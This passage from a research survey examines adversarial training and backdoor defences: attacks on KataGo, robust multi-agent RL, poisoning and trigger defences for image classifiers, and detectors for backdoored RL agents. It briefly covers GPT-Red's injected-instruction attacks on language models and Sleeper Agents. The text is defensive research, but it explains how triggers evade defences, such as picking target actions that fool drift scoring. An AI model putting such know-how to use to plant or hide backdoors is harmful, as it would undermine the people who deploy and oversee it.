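The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer instead of using adversarial training, in case the weakness came from the type of network.

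The table shows how each version did against attackers trained to beat it. "Visits" is the number of positions the program examines before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (2022 version) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
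| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

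The 27% figure is also from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The gift attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing (*Beyond the Board*, 2024). Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training the KataGo version it beat.

Most of the other attacks varied the original by changing the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. KataGo learned to defend against each variation it trained on, but not against the attack in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only meets opponents like itself has little reason to explore such positions. The transformer's failure supports this by ruling out the convolutional network as the cause, but it doesn't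 test self-play directly.

"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" concludes that none of the defences withstood new attackers. This is true at moderate levels of search, but nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo much harder for an outsider to beat when it searched more. An attacker trained only against the final version won 81% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate stalled at 4% at 4,096 visits after 1,401 GPU-days of training. Another attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits, but it had trained against every intermediate version of KataGo, which an outsider could not normally do.

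Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They suggest faster ways of generating attacks, including latent adversarial training, so that the defender can train on many more of them.

### Later tests

Go programs still seem to combine great strength with odd weaknesses. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 by conventional play in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even while giving them a nine-stone head start. The Chinese news report of his claim, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*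 (2026), includes no test of it.

The pattern from Go also appears in quantum error correction. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training reduced the known attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

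Training against a wider range of opponents hasn't solved the problem for game-playing agents either. In a two-player game studied in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new PPO opponent learned to beat the agents from every method tested, including league training, in which an agent plays a large and changing pool of opponents. The new opponent scored 0.94 against the league agents, where a score above 0.5 means it won more often than it lost. Some researchers now use this kind of test as their measure of robustness. *GARIP* (2026), for example, freezes each agent after training and reports how often a newly trained opponent beats it.

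The language-model results are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model together. The attacker writes instructions to hide in material that the defender reads, and earns no reward if the attack breaks the rules of the exercise. The defender grew almost steadily more resistant to held-out attacks. Attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, but training against several defenders at once helped to prevent this. A fixed set of held-out attacks is also an easier test than the one the Go defences failed, in which a new attacker was trained against the finished model.

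### Worst-case teammates and opponents

With several learners, the disturbance can come from the other agents' actions. M3DDPG, which Shihui Li and colleagues presented in 2019, builds on MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent's value estimate $Q_i$ takes everyone's actions into account. When M3DDPG updates agent $i$, it first shifts every other agent's action slightly in the direction that hurts agent $i$ most:

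$$\epsilon_j = -\alpha \, \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

Agent $i$ then learns to do well even if each other agent takes $a_j + \epsilon_j$ instead of $a_j$. Suppose a driver can overtake or hang back. Overtaking is worth 10, minus 5 for each metre the next car drifts, and hanging back is always worth 9. Ordinary training favours overtaking. If M3DDPG assumes a drift of 0.4 metres, overtaking is worth 8, so the driver hangs back.

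A single gradient step finds the worst case only approximately, so *ROMAX* (2021) computes a bound on the worst case. It uses M3DDPG as a baseline and adds up each method's scores on both sides of a contest. M3DDPG did not always improve on ordinary MADDPG, scoring better in one task (−1.533 against −2.187) but slightly worse in the other (−1.552 against −1.463). ROMAX scored best in both tasks.

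ROMANCE, a 2023 method by Yuan and colleagues for cooperative teams, trains a population of attackers that interfere with team members' actions. The training objective rewards the attackers for lowering the team's return and for behaving differently from each other. An evolutionary procedure then searches for further variety, and the team trains against the resulting population. This addresses the weakness reported in *GPT-Red*, where attackers converge on a few tricks.

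M3DDPG, ROMANCE and the recent papers that use adversarial training as a baseline for teams all assume that the agents trained on honest data. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes WALL, which trains a team against attacks on one member and then on the members that help it. Its baselines include Pinto and colleagues' method adapted for teams, a variant with a population of adversaries (RAP), and ROMANCE. All three were run from the ROMANCE code.

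*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a longer list:

| Baseline | What the researchers ran |
| --- | --- |
| Random action | QMIX trained while, with 30% probability, one random agent has to take a random legal action |
| FGSM | QMIX trained while a gradient-based attack alters one random agent's observation at each step, to lower its action value |
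| ATLA | QMIX trained against a learned observation attacker |
| ERNIE | A penalty that makes each agent's policy change gradually under small changes to its observation |
| ROMANCE | The official code, with its evolving population of attackers |
| WALL | QMIX trained against the Wolfpack attack |

The "ATLA" in this table is a QMIX team, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained single PPO agents. Beating it is therefore weak evidence of how the new method would compare with the LSTM and smoothness penalty that worked best on Ant.

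### Why adversarial training keeps recurring

Researchers cite adversarial training's success with image classifiers as one reason for applying it to agents. Gleave and colleagues call it a common defence with the best robustness in image classification, and say that earlier applications to agents inspired their own defence. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) similarly cites its effectiveness in supervised learning. Pinto and colleagues took their main idea from another source, control theory, where engineers had long treated disturbances as an opponent in a zero-sum game.

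According to the same survey, training against an adversary can naturally be treated as a zero-sum game. The attacker minimises the reward that the agent maximises, so both can use the same learning algorithm. It probably follows that anyone who has built a new attack can create a baseline by training an agent against it. FGSM, ATLA and WALL in the table all came about this way. Shared code, such as the ROMANCE code, makes creating such a baseline even less work.

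Adversarial training is probably also used as a baseline because it works with almost any policy that can keep learning, though this too is mostly an inference. Zhang and colleagues do state that their attacker needs no access to the agent's gradients, and the Go attackers needed only KataGo's outputs. The attacker therefore doesn't need the policy to be differentiable, except in methods such as FGSM and M3DDPG that calculate the attack from gradients.

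For backdoors, the most relevant advantage of adversarial training is that the trainer doesn't need to know the trigger. This too is an inference, since the agents in these test-time studies have no planted trigger. But the training can't produce a trigger outside the limits set for the attacker. Even within those limits, the Go results show that an attacker can search for a long time and miss a weakness that another attacker finds.

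## Adversarial training tested against poisoned data and planted triggers

Adversarial training relies on correct labels and a fixed set of permitted changes to the input. This matters more for backdoors than for test-time attacks, because a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger and may also have altered the labels. The most direct tests of adversarial training against poisoning use image classifiers.

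### When the guarantee covers a trigger

Let $x$ be a clean training image with the correct label $y$, and let $\tau(x)$ be the same image with the trigger added. If the trigger's change, $\tau(x) - x$, belongs to $\Delta$, the set of permitted changes in Mądry and colleagues' formula, then

$$L(\theta, \tau(x), y) \;\leq\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

If training makes the right side small enough, the model gives the triggered image its correct label and the backdoor fails on that image.

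The guarantee therefore requires that the trigger's change lies in $\Delta$ and that the label is correct. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and labels the image "speed limit". Adversarial training then teaches the model to answer "speed limit" for that image and every image close to it. If the clean stop sign is one of those images, the two training examples assign different labels to the same inputs, and no model can have a low loss on both. The model may still learn the correct label if far more examples have it, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

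Even a small patch trigger can fall outside $\Delta$. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker turns a 3×3 patch of a one-channel image from black to white. Each of the nine pixels changes by 1, so the Euclidean size of the change is $\sqrt{9 \times 1^2} = 3$. A common limit in adversarial training is 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.03, and the patch changes each pixel by about 32 times that limit. Changing all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 image by 8/255 is allowed, and the Euclidean size of that change is only about 1.

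Raising the limit to 1 would cover the patch, but it would also let an attacker replace the whole picture with a different one, so no single label could be correct for every permitted change.

### Faint changes to correctly labelled data

Both conditions can hold for one type of untriggered poisoning. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, study attackers who make small changes to training images but leave the correct labels, so that the trained model does badly on clean images. If $x_i$ is a clean image and $\hat{x}_i$ the altered version, at most $\epsilon$ away, then

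$$L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;\leq\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, \hat{x}_i + \delta, y_i)$$

because one of the changes that the trainer considers is the one that undoes the attack. Averaging over the data gives their main theorem, which states that the loss on clean data can't exceed the adversarial loss on the poisoned data. The trainer doesn't need to know which images the attacker altered. If the trainer's limit is smaller than the attacker's, the inequality can fail. If it is larger, the inequality holds, but the bound may be too loose to be useful.

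Tao and colleagues illustrate this with data that have one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while each weak feature averages +0.01 or −0.01, all with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02, which reverses the sign of its average. With 40,000 weak features, the best classifier for the clean data is 99% accurate. The best classifier for the poisoned data is 9% accurate on clean inputs, because it gives every weak feature a weight with the wrong sign. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.02 produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and is 84% accurate.

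Adversarial training reportedly withstood six attacks on real image datasets. But the accompanying theorem concerns accuracy on clean images and doesn't show that a trigger will fail.

### A patch that became more effective

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training can make a backdoor attack more effective. They added a small patch to 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and kept the correct labels. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially, limiting the adversarial change to each pixel to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Each cell in the table gives the result of normal training, then that of adversarial training.

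| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under test-time attack | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 90% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

The labels were correct here, but the patch was far outside the per-pixel limit. In Weng and colleagues' explanation, adversarial training keeps altering faint details, so the network learns to rely on bold features that survive, such as a patch that appears only with the target class. The success rate of even a single-pixel trigger rose from 31.1% to 69.8% on CIFAR10.

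A subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a small region, also became more effective (33.5% to 72.4%). Weng and colleagues treat this as an exception because people barely notice the change. But removing blue can change a pixel's value by much more than 8/255, so the trigger may still be a strong signal to the network.

*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (NeurIPS 2020) describes its result as a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The conference's meta-review recommends a narrower claim, that robust networks more readily pick up triggers that agree with the class label. This fits the main experiments better, since they all used correctly labelled triggers.

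Adversarial training also seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method that Kiourti and colleagues tried on TrojDRL, reduced the success rate of a complex ImageNet trigger from 49.7% to 4.0% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 96.3% to 39.8% in a normally trained one. However, the normally trained network had learned from mislabelled images and the adversarially trained one from correctly labelled images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

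### The type of perturbation decides the result

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested several types of adversarial training against several types of trigger. Per-pixel training slightly changes pixel values, while spatial training slightly moves the pixels. The triggers included a 3×3 checkerboard patch and a "blended" trigger, a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image. The table gives their CIFAR10 results.

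| Trigger | Adversarial training | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | Per-pixel, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | Per-pixel, 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Patch | Spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended | Per-pixel, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

The blended-picture trigger still succeeded about 80% of the time against spatial adversarial training. Any type of adversarial training easily defeated WaNet, another whole-image trigger, which warps the image slightly.

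Gao and colleagues confirm part of Weng and colleagues' finding. With per-pixel training, the patch attack's success rose with the limit up to 12/255, a range that includes the 8/255 used in the earlier study. They add that it fell again at 16/255, and that spatial training stopped the patch with a smaller loss of accuracy. (Elsewhere they give 100% success for the patch without any defence, which leaves no room for a rise, so the figures may come from different versions of the attack.)

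The guarantee doesn't explain these successes. A patch that turns black pixels white changes them by about 16 times even the 16/255 limit, and slightly changing the pixels of a clean image doesn't generally produce a checkerboard. The per-pixel limit of 4/255 covers a blended picture only if its opacity is below about 1.6% or its colours are close to those of the image underneath.

Gao and colleagues suggest that spatial changes distort the patch during training, so the network can't learn to associate it with a label. The defence would then work by disrupting the trigger rather than covering it. Random spatial changes left the patch with a 45% success rate, compared with 3% for spatial adversarial training at about the same accuracy.

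A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the right type of training, so Gao and colleagues combined per-pixel and spatial changes. They tested the combination against seven versions of four attacks, most of which used false labels. The table gives averages on CIFAR10.

| Defence | How it works | Needs clean data | Accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 94.4% | 97.2% |
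| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that clean images don't activate, then retrains | Yes | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| NAD | Fine-tunes the model under the guidance of a second model | Yes | 88.2% | 7.8% |
| DPSGD | Limits each example's influence and adds noise to updates | No | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| ABL | Finds suspicious examples early in training and unlearns them | No | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Combined adversarial training | Trains on per-pixel and spatial changes | No | 81.6% | 2.4% |

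The combination gave the lowest average attack success but lost 13 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR100, it lost 20 points, and one blended trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time. NAD kept more accuracy on both datasets and may be preferable if the defender has clean data.

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack that assumes the attacker knows about the defence. It succeeded less than 3% of the time against per-pixel training at 8/255. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the new attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time even without a defence, and the simple patch succeeds more often against per-pixel training. They didn't test the new attack against the combined method.

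### Training on simulated poison

Ordinary adversarial training alters an image to make the model misclassify that same image. A poisoner alters some images to make the model misclassify others. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, therefore simulate the poisoner during training. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Split the images at random into pretend poisons and pretend targets.
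2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Use a known poisoning attack to alter the pretend poisons, so that learning from them would push the model towards the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

To simulate a backdoor, the trainer also alters the targets, as a trigger would. The trainer takes only five steps to prepare its poison, while the real attack that Geiping and colleagues use as their main example takes 250. However, the trainer can work with the current model, which a real attacker can't see. The defender doesn't need clean data or the real trigger, but must choose a limit on the size of the changes.

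Geiping and colleagues report that the defence works against several kinds of poisoning, including attacks adapted to it, and reduces accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does. Gao and colleagues later called its performance against backdoors unsatisfactory. The two judgements needn't conflict, because simulating one attack well doesn't ensure protection against a trigger that works differently. The method also keeps the labels it receives, including any that an attacker has changed.

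### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears once the attacks are set beside the changes that each defender trained on.

| Study | Labels on poisoned images | Attacker's change | Defender's training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tao and colleagues | Correct | Small change to the image | Changes of similar size | Accuracy largely recovers |
| Weng and colleagues | Correct | Mainly a conspicuous patch | Small per-pixel changes | Backdoor succeeds more often |
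| Gao and colleagues | Correct or false | Patch or whole-image trigger | Per-pixel, spatial or both | Depends on the pairing |
| Geiping and colleagues | Correct in the main example | Small changes that affect other images | Simulated poison | Reported protection against several attacks |

Tao and colleagues support their result with a proof that covers their attack. The other results come from experiments on attacks that no such proof covers, and there adversarial training may disrupt a trigger or make it easier to learn. Weng and colleagues give good evidence of a trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness for small per-pixel changes and conspicuous patches, but Gao and colleagues' results show that it does not hold for every type of adversarial training.

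### Removing one shared trigger after training

A backdoor trigger usually has to work on many inputs, whereas an ordinary adversarial change needs to fool the model only on one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, use this difference in a method called I-BAU. The defender has a finished model and a small set of clean images, and solves

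$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

This formula differs from Mądry and colleagues' only in that the maximum is outside the average, so all the images share a single change $\delta$. The images are clean, so their labels are correct. Zeng and colleagues set $C$ to 10 in Euclidean size, well above the 3×3 patch's size of 3. If each image had its own change, a limit this large could turn many images into pictures of something else. A single change that has to work on every image is much more restricted, and they found that a large limit did little harm to clean accuracy.

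They first tried ordinary adversarial training with a shared change, alternately finding $\delta$ and updating the weights. The results varied widely over 20 runs. One problem is that each update treats $\delta$ as fixed, although the most damaging change depends on the weights. I-BAU adds a term for this dependence. If $H(\delta, \theta)$ is the average loss above and $\delta(\theta)$ the change found for weights $\theta$, the gradient is

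$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta), \theta) + \left(\nabla\delta(\theta)\right)^{\top} \nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta), \theta)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta H$ and $\nabla_\delta H$ are the gradients of $H$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ and the change $\delta$. The first term is the usual update, and the second accounts for how $\delta$ responds to the weights. The formula that Zeng and colleagues use for this response is exact only where $\nabla_\delta H = 0$, which makes the second term zero. The correction is therefore approximate whenever it is nonzero, and its usefulness has to be judged from the experiments.

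In those experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data and the defender had 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR10, I-BAU reduced a patch attack's success rate from 98.3% to 12.3%, close to the 10% expected by chance, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.4%. Another attack used a single trigger to make the model label images from each class as the next class. This attack still succeeded 82.9% of the time after Neural Cleanse was applied, because that method only works if a trigger targets a few classes. I-BAU reduced the success rate to 10.5%, and accuracy fell by 6 points.

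I-BAU also worked with only 100 clean images, although accuracy fell by 8 points. The backdoor may not be permanently gone even if the attack rarely succeeds after this kind of training, because further training can bring it back, as it did in the pirate-speaking language models.

### HARVEY and the baselines it uses

These studies are from 2020 to 2022. A more recent defence, HARVEY, removes poisoned examples instead of training on altered ones. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, start from the observation that networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. They use this to build a deliberately backdoored model that can pick out the poison:

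1. Train a model normally and select the half of the examples that it has learned best.
2. Train a new model on that half and make it unlearn the rest. Use it to make a better selection, and repeat.
3. Use an earlier version of this model to rescue clean examples that the selection has wrongly caught.
4. Discard the remaining suspects and train a fresh model on everything else.

HARVEY flags an example as suspect if the backdoored model gives its label a probability above one half. On CIFAR10 with ResNet18, it reduced the average success rate of six attacks from nearly 100% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at about 93.6%. It flagged 99.7% of the poisoned images, though about a third of the images it flagged were clean. The whole process took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

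Zhao and Wressnegger compare HARVEY with four defences, ABL, DBD, D-ST and CBD, which they chose because none needs clean reference data. That criterion excludes I-BAU but not Gao and colleagues' combined adversarial training, which also needs no clean data. HARVEY's results therefore don't show that it would beat adversarial training under the same conditions. A developer might still prefer HARVEY because it reduces accuracy much less.

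Comparing figures across studies is risky. On CIFAR10, for example, the average attack success rate against ABL was 61.2% in Gao and colleagues' tests but 11.2% in Zhao and Wressnegger's. Both used ResNet18, but their attacks differed, for example in the poisoning rate for patches (1% and 10%, respectively).

### What carries over to learning agents

A false reward, such as TrojDRL's bonus for the target action, is the equivalent of a false label for an agent. An agent that trains on slightly altered versions of the poisoned observations learns to take the target action in response to anything close to the trigger. Adversarial Inception's false action records cause the same problem.

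Adversarial training might nevertheless drown out a rare trigger if the training adversary happened to produce it. Suppose the agent sees the trigger in two kinds of step. In poisoned steps, the target action earns +1 and any other action −1. In the rest, the adversary has added the trigger to a clean observation and the rewards are genuine, so the target action costs the agent $g$ compared with its best action. If a share $q$ of these steps are poisoned, and later rewards don't matter, the agent learns to avoid the target action when

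$$(1-q)\,g > 2q$$

With $q = 1\%$, this is true whenever $g$ is above about 0.02. But if the adversary never produces the trigger, every step that contains it is poisoned ($q = 100\%$), and the agent has no reason to avoid the target action. Similarly, the prompt search in *Sleeper Agents* failed to find the real trigger.

The robust training methods tested on agents mostly limit how far each number in an observation can change. Flipping the yes/no field used as the trigger in the bitcoin and network-defence tasks would exceed a small limit, as would TrojDRL's 3×3 patch if it contrasted strongly with the background. Spatial training is hard to transfer to agents because the correct action often depends on where things are. A stop sign is still a stop sign after its pixels move slightly, but moving the ball in Breakout may change where the paddle should go. Lidar readings and market data have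 no direct equivalent of moving pixels.

Triggers that last many steps are harder still to defend against. When BackdooRL's opponent stands still, each observation is genuine and only the sequence activates the backdoor, so a limit on changes to single observations doesn't apply. A defender would need an adversary that can produce whole sequences of behaviour, along with correct examples of how the agent should respond. Tao and colleagues exclude sequential data from their theorem because an attacker could exploit the dependence between examples. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because changing the agent's policy also changes the data it collects next.

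I-BAU's use of one perturbation across all inputs may suit agents better when the trigger is a fixed patch that the attacker adds at many steps. The defender would need trustworthy observations and a reliable source of correct actions, such as a clean policy or further training in an environment the attacker can't reach. PolicyCleanse already applies a similar idea to opponents' movements.

HARVEY would be easier to adapt to stored datasets than to agents that learn as they act, but removing single steps could break up sequences some learners need. Its main tests also used far more poison than many attacks on agents do. The usual rate was 10%, compared with 0.025% for TrojDRL. At a rate as low as TrojDRL's, HARVEY's initial selection might contain too little poison to produce a strongly backdoored model.

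## Which defences are compared across single-agent and multi-agent settings

Most defences for backdoored agents look for the trigger, clean the agent's observations or watch for unusual actions. *BehaviorGuard* compares eight of them on single agents attacked with TrojDRL, competing agents attacked with BackdooRL and cooperative teams attacked with MARNet. The defender has a finished policy and doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor or what the trigger might be.

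### The seven existing defences

The simplest defence in the comparison is to retrain the policy with PPO. Three others come from image classification. Neural Cleanse, as used in the TrojDRL tests, searches for a small pattern that changes the model's output. FeatureRE also reconstructs a trigger, but searches the network's internal features as well as the pixels. STRIP blends each incoming image with others. Blending usually changes a model's output, so an unchanged output suggests that a trigger is controlling it.

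Bharti and colleagues' sanitisation method (2022) cleans each observation before the agent sees it. The defender records clean observations and finds the directions in which they vary most. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the agent receives only the part of the observation $s$ that lies along them:

$$\tilde{s} = U U^\top s$$

The corner of a Breakout screen hardly changes during play, so a patch there lies almost entirely outside the retained directions, and the projection removes it.

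Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, look for the trigger with the help of the agent's value network. An attacker who pays a bonus in triggered states also teaches this network to expect high rewards there. BIRD therefore searches for a small, compact change $\Delta$ to the observations that raises the estimated value as much as possible. It then adds $\Delta$ to every observation in a clean environment and measures the real reward:

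$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{max}}$$

Here $\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta)$ and $\bar\eta(\pi)$ are the average rewards with and without the change $\Delta$, and $\eta_{max}$ is the largest possible difference. When $\Delta$ is present, a backdoored agent predicts more reward but receives much less, so $\phi$ is close to −1. For a clean agent, $\phi$ should be about zero or positive. BIRD flags a policy if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower, so it would miss a trigger that lowers the average reward by 80% of $\eta_{max}$. To remove a backdoor, BIRD fine-tunes the policy with $\Delta$ present. It also reinitialises some neurons, because the real trigger may differ from $\Delta$.

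Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, instead look for the trigger in recordings of the agent's failures:

1. Record the agent in an environment where the attacker may be showing the trigger.
2. Train a model to predict each episode's outcome, and use it to find the steps that contributed most to the failures.
3. At those steps, find a small set of observation features that is enough to produce the same action. Their average values form the suspected trigger.
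4. Retrain the agent with this trigger present, while limiting how much its behaviour changes in clean states.

SHINE doesn't need a clean environment, but it can't find a trigger that the attacker hasn't yet shown. BIRD can search for a trigger before deployment, but it needs a clean environment and the value network, which a supplier may not provide.

### Scoring drift in action probabilities

BehaviorGuard ignores the trigger and looks only at how the policy distributes probability among its actions. If $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$ at step $t$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs, the action's deviation from normal is

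$$z_{t,k} = \frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The drift score is half the sum of the squared deviations of all $K$ actions:

$$D_t = \frac{z_{t,1}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2}{2}$$

Suppose an agent has four actions, each with an average probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If a trigger raises one probability to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01, the score is about 35. An ordinary step with probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 scores only 1.

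The score works less well on a decisive agent. Suppose an agent normally gives its chosen action a probability of 0.97 and uses all four actions equally often. The standard deviation of each probability is then about 0.42, and every ordinary step scores 2. A triggered step that gives the target action a probability of 0.97 also scores 2, because the score doesn't depend on whether the action suits the situation. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a target action that the agent already takes often and confidently.

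BehaviorGuard scores each run by combining its average drift with the share of steps whose drift is unusual. It flags runs that score above the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs should cause false alarms. In competitive games, it also measures how abruptly the drift changes from one step to the next. Doing so raised the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, from 0.80–0.84 to 0.96–0.98.

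A separate procedure corrects the agent's actions during play:

1. From clean runs, record the most common action at each time step.
2. During deployment, check whether each step's drift exceeds the 95th percentile of clean steps.
3. After five such steps in a row, replace the agent's action with the recorded one with a probability of 50%, for as long as the drift stays high.

The replacement action depends only on the time step, not on what the agent sees. In a car, it might steer for a bend the car has already passed.

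The method also depends on clean reference runs, but *BehaviorGuard* doesn't specify whether they come from the suspect policy or from one known to be clean. This matters because *BehaviorGuard* claims that backdoored policies drift even without a trigger. If the reference runs came from the suspect policy, its untriggered behaviour would count as normal by definition. If they came from a clean policy, the defender would need one for the same task and might prefer to use that policy instead of the suspect one.

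### How the defences compare

The table gives average scores for Atari games and win rates for the other tasks. The last four columns show results with the trigger present. COMA, like QMIX, is an algorithm for training cooperative teams.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | No defence | Retraining | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 309.0 | 570.9 | 517.8 |
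| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 752.0 | 951.5 | 783.2 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 27.7% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 37.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |
| Team trained with QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 82.6% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 94.2% |

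SHINE does better than BehaviorGuard in Breakout, Space Invaders and the QMIX team. BehaviorGuard leads in the other five rows, though by less than one percentage point in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. Its clearest advantage is speed. Preparing the defence and running 1,000 Atari episodes took 35 minutes with BehaviorGuard, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE.

The paper says retraining fails in all the competitive games, but retraining recovered 31% of the lost wins in You Shall Not Pass, 60% in the ant race and 70% in Sumo. BackdooRL reports similar results from fine-tuning its own agents.

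BehaviorGuard's Breakout score is suspiciously high. The defended agent scored 72 points more with the trigger present than the undefended agent did without the trigger. Over 1,000 episodes, chance would account for a difference of only about 10 points. SHINE's high score could come from its extra training, but BehaviorGuard doesn't train the agent. The paper attributes such gains to "regularization effects" without testing this. The score may be high because the game unfolded in nearly the same way each time, so repeating actions from a successful run worked well. If so, the defence might do much worse in a less predictable environment.

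The competitive results are also hard to interpret because the drift formula needs a separate probability for each action. The paper describes these games as having continuous actions, but lists an extension to continuous-action policies as future work. It doesn't explain how the score was calculated for these games.

*BehaviorGuard* also tests three harder attacks. One is Adversarial Inception, which keeps altered rewards within the normal range. The others use triggers that last several steps, one against a single agent and one against a cooperative team. The table gives the average recovery, calculated as

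$$\frac{\text{defended score} - \text{undefended score with trigger}}{\text{undefended score without trigger} - \text{undefended score with trigger}}$$

so that 1 means full recovery.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Adversarial Inception | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Trigger over several steps, single agent | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
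| Trigger over several steps, team | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

BIRD's weak result against Adversarial Inception makes sense because the attack can work with only a small rise in the value of triggered states, leaving little for BIRD's search to find. However, none of these attacks was adapted to BehaviorGuard. Its developers leave testing against attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work, and acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require new reference runs.

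### Ordinary-looking triggers and neural activity

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) show in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* that subspace projection fails if the trigger resembles normal play. They trained a Breakout agent to respond to a missing tile in the wall. Tiles often disappear during play, but the game's rules make this particular gap impossible. The projection removed a white patch from the corner but left the gap, and the agent still failed. Changing the number of clean samples or retained directions didn't help much.

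Results for the projection vary widely even with ordinary patches. In *BehaviorGuard*, the projection reduced the Breakout agent's normal score from 445.3 to 212.2, and the agent scored about the same with the trigger present. In the Plan2Cleanse tests, it was the best defence against the trigger in both Atari games. The studies used different triggers and probably different amounts of clean data, so one poor result doesn't show that the method is poor.

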